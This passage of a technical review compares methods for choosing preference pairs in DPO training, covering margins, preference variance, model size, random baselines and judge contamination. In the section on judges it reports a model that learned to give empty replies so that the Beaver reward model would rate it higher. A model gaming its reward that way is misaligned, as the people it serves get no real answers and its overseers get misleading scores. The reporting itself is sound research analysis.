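Other groups report success selecting pairs with small implicit margins. Huang and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential, which is higher when the explicit margin is large and the implicit margin is small. The two models they trained on these pairs beat the same models trained on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts. Selecting by either margin alone also beat random selection, but by less.

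Alignment potential's lead over the explicit margin was less steady in the later experiments, in which the models wrote new prompts and responses and each metric chose 10,000 of the resulting pairs. The lead was 2.9 and 2.6 points for Llama with two training methods, but only 0.6 and 0.1 for Gemma. Alignment potential also has a weight to tune, which the plain margins do not, and choosing the best setting can exaggerate its lead. If five settings were equally good and their results varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the five would look 1.2 points better than average.

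Qi and colleagues kept only the 10% of pairs with the lowest signed implicit margins. On each of four datasets, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 0.9 to 1.3 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than one trained on random pairs. Reward models trained on the selected pairs were 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points more accurate than those trained on random pairs. Each AlpacaEval 2 gain is within sampling error, but all four favor the selected pairs, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if the method made no difference.

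The table compares the designs on datasets built from UltraFeedback's prompts. The gains are in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Study | Pairs kept | Source of the score | Source of the labels | Gain over random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Largest 10% of explicit margins | Skywork reward model | GPT-4 | 4.3 and 3.5 |
| Deng and colleagues | Largest 10% of implicit margins | Small model trained on 2,000 of the pairs | GPT-4 | 7.0 and 7.0 |
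| Huang and colleagues | Top 40% by alignment potential | ArmoRM and the model to be trained | ArmoRM | 2.5 and 6.2 |
| Qi and colleagues | Smallest 10% of signed implicit margins | Borrowed model, aligned on other data | GPT-4 | 0.9 |

The second and fourth rows conflict most directly, since they take pairs from opposite ends of what looks like the same scale. In the 2,000-pair experiment, the UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit margins lowered the win rate by 46 points, whereas the most negative 10% in the experiment by Qi and colleagues raised it by about 1 point.

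The source of the score probably accounts for much of this. A model trained on a sample of UltraFeedback gives very negative margins to pairs that contradict the rest of UltraFeedback, many of which may be mislabelled. If the model was aligned on other data, the pairs with very negative margins are those that contradict that data, which may have little to do with whether their labels are right. If the ranking were nearly unrelated to label correctness, its lowest 10% would resemble a random sample, and we would expect an effect of about 1 point. The subsets also differ in size. The 2,000 pairs are only about 3% of UltraFeedback, so they come from a more extreme part of the ranking. However, Qi and colleagues checked several other pairs of borrowed models and found that the choice made little difference, and they rule out response length as the sole explanation.

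The conflict with Huang and colleagues has a different cause. They favor pairs with implicit margins near zero, but in the first table such pairs did worse than random ones on all three datasets, by 3 to 6 points. However, they compute the implicit margin before any preference training, when it measures how predictable the responses are to the model. Their labels also came from a reward model that compared several responses to each prompt, so a small implicit margin was less likely to mean that neither response was better. The explicit half of their score removes such near-ties anyway.

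A single experiment could settle most of this by computing the implicit margin with both kinds of model on one dataset, training on the top, middle and bottom tenth of each ranking, and repeating every run with several seeds. So far, each group has tested its own version of the score with its own labels.

Gao and colleagues' results support choosing large margins, since low validation loss is equivalent to high signed margin. Training on the easier half of UltraFeedback rather than the full dataset raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for a Mistral model and from 18.2% to 24.9% for a Llama model. Raw win rates rose by 16.4 and 9.8 points, so correcting for length removes about three-tenths of the raw gain. This is consistent with their observation that the method favors longer responses.

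The researchers compared models trained on the easy pairs with a baseline trained on the full dataset, but they took the baseline's scores from an earlier paper, whose training settings may have differed. However, they also tracked models through training on randomly ordered data. Halfway through training, these models had seen a random half of the dataset, so they served as a rough control group. Models trained on the easy pairs did better than this control group. Showing the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as going from easiest to hardest, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs.

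### A confound inside the margin

A large explicit margin can come from a very good chosen response or a very bad rejected one, so selecting by margin also selects, to some extent, for good chosen responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tried to separate the two effects. They used a large Skywork reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from best to worst, then built training sets from different combinations and averaged three runs for each.

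When the worst response was always rejected, replacing the best response with the second-worst as the chosen one lowered the length-controlled win rate from 36.5% to 25.8%. When the best response was always chosen, replacing the worst response with the second-best as the rejected one lowered it from 36.5% to 33.6%. Both replacements shrink the margin, but changing the chosen response had nearly four times the effect.

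Pan and colleagues then varied the margin and the quality of the chosen response separately. A set with large margins scored 4.6 points higher than one with small margins (33.0% against 28.4%), but its chosen responses were also better on average. When they kept the same chosen responses and changed only the rejected ones, the larger margin raised the score by 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in another.

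They also derived a formula that helps explain the asymmetry. Let π_w and π_l be the probabilities that a given response appears in the data as the chosen and the rejected one. If the two are drawn independently, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

π(y|x) ∝ [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β) · π_ref(y|x)

When β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, π_l and π_ref cancel and the trained model reproduces π_w, so it can be no better than the chosen responses. When β is small, and the chosen responses are fixed while the model keeps generating new rejected ones, DPO is close to plain imitation of the chosen responses. In an experiment on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached 37.6% and imitation alone reached 35.8%.

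The result makes a successful subset experiment weaker evidence that margins measure preference strength. If selecting pairs with large margins improves training, the reason may be the quality of one response rather than the difference between the two. The result also supports the objection by Lee and colleagues that margins ignore how good the responses are. The evidence still depends on a reward model's quality scores, which are hard to compare across prompts, so the experiments that vary responses within the same prompts are more convincing.

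### Preference variance

Some metrics score the prompt before anyone picks a pair of responses. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, have the model write five responses and use a reward model to predict the probability that each would beat each of the others. Preference variance is the average squared distance of these probabilities from one half. It is zero if the reward model scores all the responses equally and approaches 0.25 if every comparison is one-sided.

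With two responses, preference variance equals (σ(m) − ½)², where m is the explicit margin, so it ranks prompts exactly as the absolute margin does. With more responses, the rankings can differ. For example, suppose one prompt's responses score 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and another's score 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0. The first prompt has the larger maximum gap but the lower preference variance (0.10 against 0.14), because more of the second prompt's comparisons have a clear winner.

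Guo and colleagues trained each of two models on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, on a random half, and on the half with the lowest variance. The top half beat the random half in length-controlled win rate by 1.3 and 0.2 points for the two models on UltraFeedback, and by 2.6 and 3.4 points on a collection of real user conversations. These differences are small, but all favor the high-variance half, which conflicts with the advice of Lee and colleagues, who discard the prompts whose responses vary most.

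High-variance prompts also beat prompts chosen for the largest gap between any two responses, in all six combinations of dataset and reward model. The paper reports that this advantage grew when the reward model was weaker, but its figures don't support this. On HH-RLHF, the lead in raw win rate was 1.0 point with the smallest reward model and 2.0 points with the two larger ones.

According to the mathematical argument, a prompt's gradient, which determines how much the model changes, can't exceed a constant times the cube root of the variance. This limit shows that the model learns little from prompts with very low variance, but not that it learns much from those with high variance. The limit also falls slowly, since a prompt with 1/125 of the variance has a fifth of the limit. A large update is also harmful if the label is wrong.

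Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback's prompts gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the whole dataset. The experiment didn't include a random 10% for comparison, so the difference can't be attributed to the selection rule. Guo and colleagues also describe the labels as human, but GPT-4 supplied them.

### Larger models can use harder pairs

If validation loss measures difficulty, a more capable model should be able to learn from more of the high-loss pairs. Gao and colleagues tested this with Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on the clean dataset of about 7,000 pairs in order of increasing loss, as in their label-flipping experiment, and measured performance during training. They fitted a parabola to the results of ten runs per model and took its peak as the best share of the data to use. The peak was at 64% for the smallest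 model and 81% for the largest.

The difference amounts to about 1,200 pairs that seem to help the largest model and hurt the smallest. Wrong labels can't easily explain this, because a larger model should gain nothing from learning them. The hardest fifth hurt even the 14-billion-parameter model, and those pairs could be mislabelled or too difficult.

The small model might instead have peaked earlier because it starts to deteriorate after fewer training steps on any data. The pairs came in a fixed order, so using a larger share of the data also meant training for more steps. This explanation could be tested by finding the peaks for randomly ordered pairs. If the small model still peaked earlier, its limit would have little to do with difficulty.

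Deng and colleagues report similar results, with GPT-4 as judge. Training on a selected 10% of the dataset instead of all of it raised the length-controlled win rate by 6.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by only 0.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. Their method removes most pairs with low or negative margins, and those pairs apparently harmed the larger model less. This evidence is weaker because the discarded 90% also contained easy pairs.

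Training value should depend on what a model already knows as well as on its size. When Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs ranked by a 3-billion-parameter one, it improved, but slightly less than when it ranked the pairs itself. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) found something similar with *Data-DPO*, which selects single examples for teaching models to answer questions about images and, despite its name, uses no preference pairs from human or AI judges. The method gives the target model one training step on a small batch, records how far the loss on each example falls, and trains a scorer to predict which examples the model learns from most readily. Selection worked worse when the measurements came from a copy of the model that had already trained on 5% of the data. The final method also uses general quality and diversity to select examples, so its overall success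 isn't evidence for the model-specific score alone.

A fast fall in loss would be a risky guide to the quality of preference pairs because, as an earlier section described, models learn consistently reversed preferences as quickly as correct ones.

### When random selection wins

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) reports the most careful negative result. It studies online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new responses during training and a judge labels some of them. It compares random selection with a method that first picks the prompts whose answers are least predictable and then, among those, the pairs with the largest absolute implicit margins. The experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with four models of up to 7 billion parameters, six judges and three seeds for each setting.

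Random selection had a higher average win rate than the active method in 17 of the 27 settings. With GPT-5 as the judge, random selection won 54.7% of comparisons with the starting model (standard deviation across seeds of 0.1 points), and the active method won 49.0% (0.9 points). With GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness, random selection's lead ranged from 3 points for one model to 19 for another. The active method took 181 seconds per round, and random selection took 9.

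The active method did have one advantage, which was that its runs stayed stable in some settings where a random-selection run collapsed and the model lost much of its general ability. For Gemma-2B on harmlessness, with labels from the Beaver safety reward model, accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of 9.6 points under random selection but didn't fall under the active method. On UltraFeedback, however, runs collapsed under both methods.

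The study doesn't refute the offline experiments, because it tests only one rule, which selects the pairs with the largest margins before anyone knows the sign of those margins. The model may already rank such a pair correctly, in which case DPO barely learns from it, or may rank it wrongly. Qi and colleagues would choose only the wrongly ranked pairs, and Deng and colleagues only the correctly ranked ones. New responses with fresh labels also contain no old annotation errors for a metric to remove. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well.

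Even among their runs that didn't collapse, win rates often varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 1 to 5 points. Offline training on a fixed dataset may vary less, but a 1-point gain from a single run per method is hard to distinguish from luck.

### When the judge is also the source

All these tests assume that the outcome is measured independently of the score. When it isn't, the problem is called criterion contamination, and it takes several forms in this literature.

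The clearest case comes from the online experiments, where the same model labelled the training pairs and judged the result. In one run of Gemma-2B with Beaver as the judge, Oh and colleagues examined 16 responses at a time. The average length fell from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps, and from step 500 every response they examined was empty. The model's win rate, as judged by Beaver, rose from 50% to over 70%. Empty replies are harmless, and the model had learned to produce what Beaver rewarded. Another model, trained on labels from an older reward model, answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election.

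The same problem could affect the comparisons with GPT-5, because GPT-5 was also both labeller and judge. But the same judge evaluated both selection methods, so this would favor one method only if models learned the judge's preferences more efficiently from its pairs.

Gao and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM as the judge in most of their analysis, including the experiment on model size. Their validation losses didn't come from ArmoRM, so the contamination is indirect. High-loss pairs often conflict with the majority of the dataset. If ArmoRM's ratings favor the same kinds of responses as the majority, training on unusual pairs will lower those ratings even when people would like the result. This objection doesn't explain away the improvement from dropping the hardest half of UltraFeedback, which also appeared when GPT-4 was the judge. The shift from 64% to 81% was not confirmed this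 way. Gao and colleagues also chose to keep half of UltraFeedback after seeing results on AlpacaEval 2's 805 questions, which may have inflated the later scores on that benchmark. On Arena-Hard, which uses different questions, the win rate still rose from 10.4% to 17.0% for Mistral and from 15.9% to 24.1% for Llama.

If they had selected pairs by ArmoRM's explicit margin instead, using ArmoRM as the judge would have made the test circular. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by using GPT-4 models to judge the trained models, although ArmoRM supplied both their labels and their explicit margins. Their results can therefore count as evidence of training value, but not of label correctness.

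Corrected labels introduce the same problem less visibly. Suppose a reward model's rankings match 75% of the labels in a dataset, and a developer reverses the rest. The rankings now match every label. If the developer sets aside some of these pairs as a test set, a metric based on the same reward model will look perfect on it, even if the original labels were right. Gao and colleagues kept their test fair by using the corrected labels only for training and using GPT-4 to judge the outcome. However, the small gain they found suggests that mislabelling is not the main problem only if ArmoRM's corrections were mostly right.

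GPT-4, the judge for AlpacaEval 2, is not neutral towards models trained on UltraFeedback, since it labelled the data. A metric that finds the pairs most typical of GPT-4's preferences would do well on AlpacaEval 2 for that reason alone. Benchmarks with checkable answers avoid this problem, but they measure correctness rather than preference. When Pan and colleagues improved the chosen responses from second-worst to best, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 10.7 points, and the share of correct answers on a school mathematics test rose by 1.1 points.
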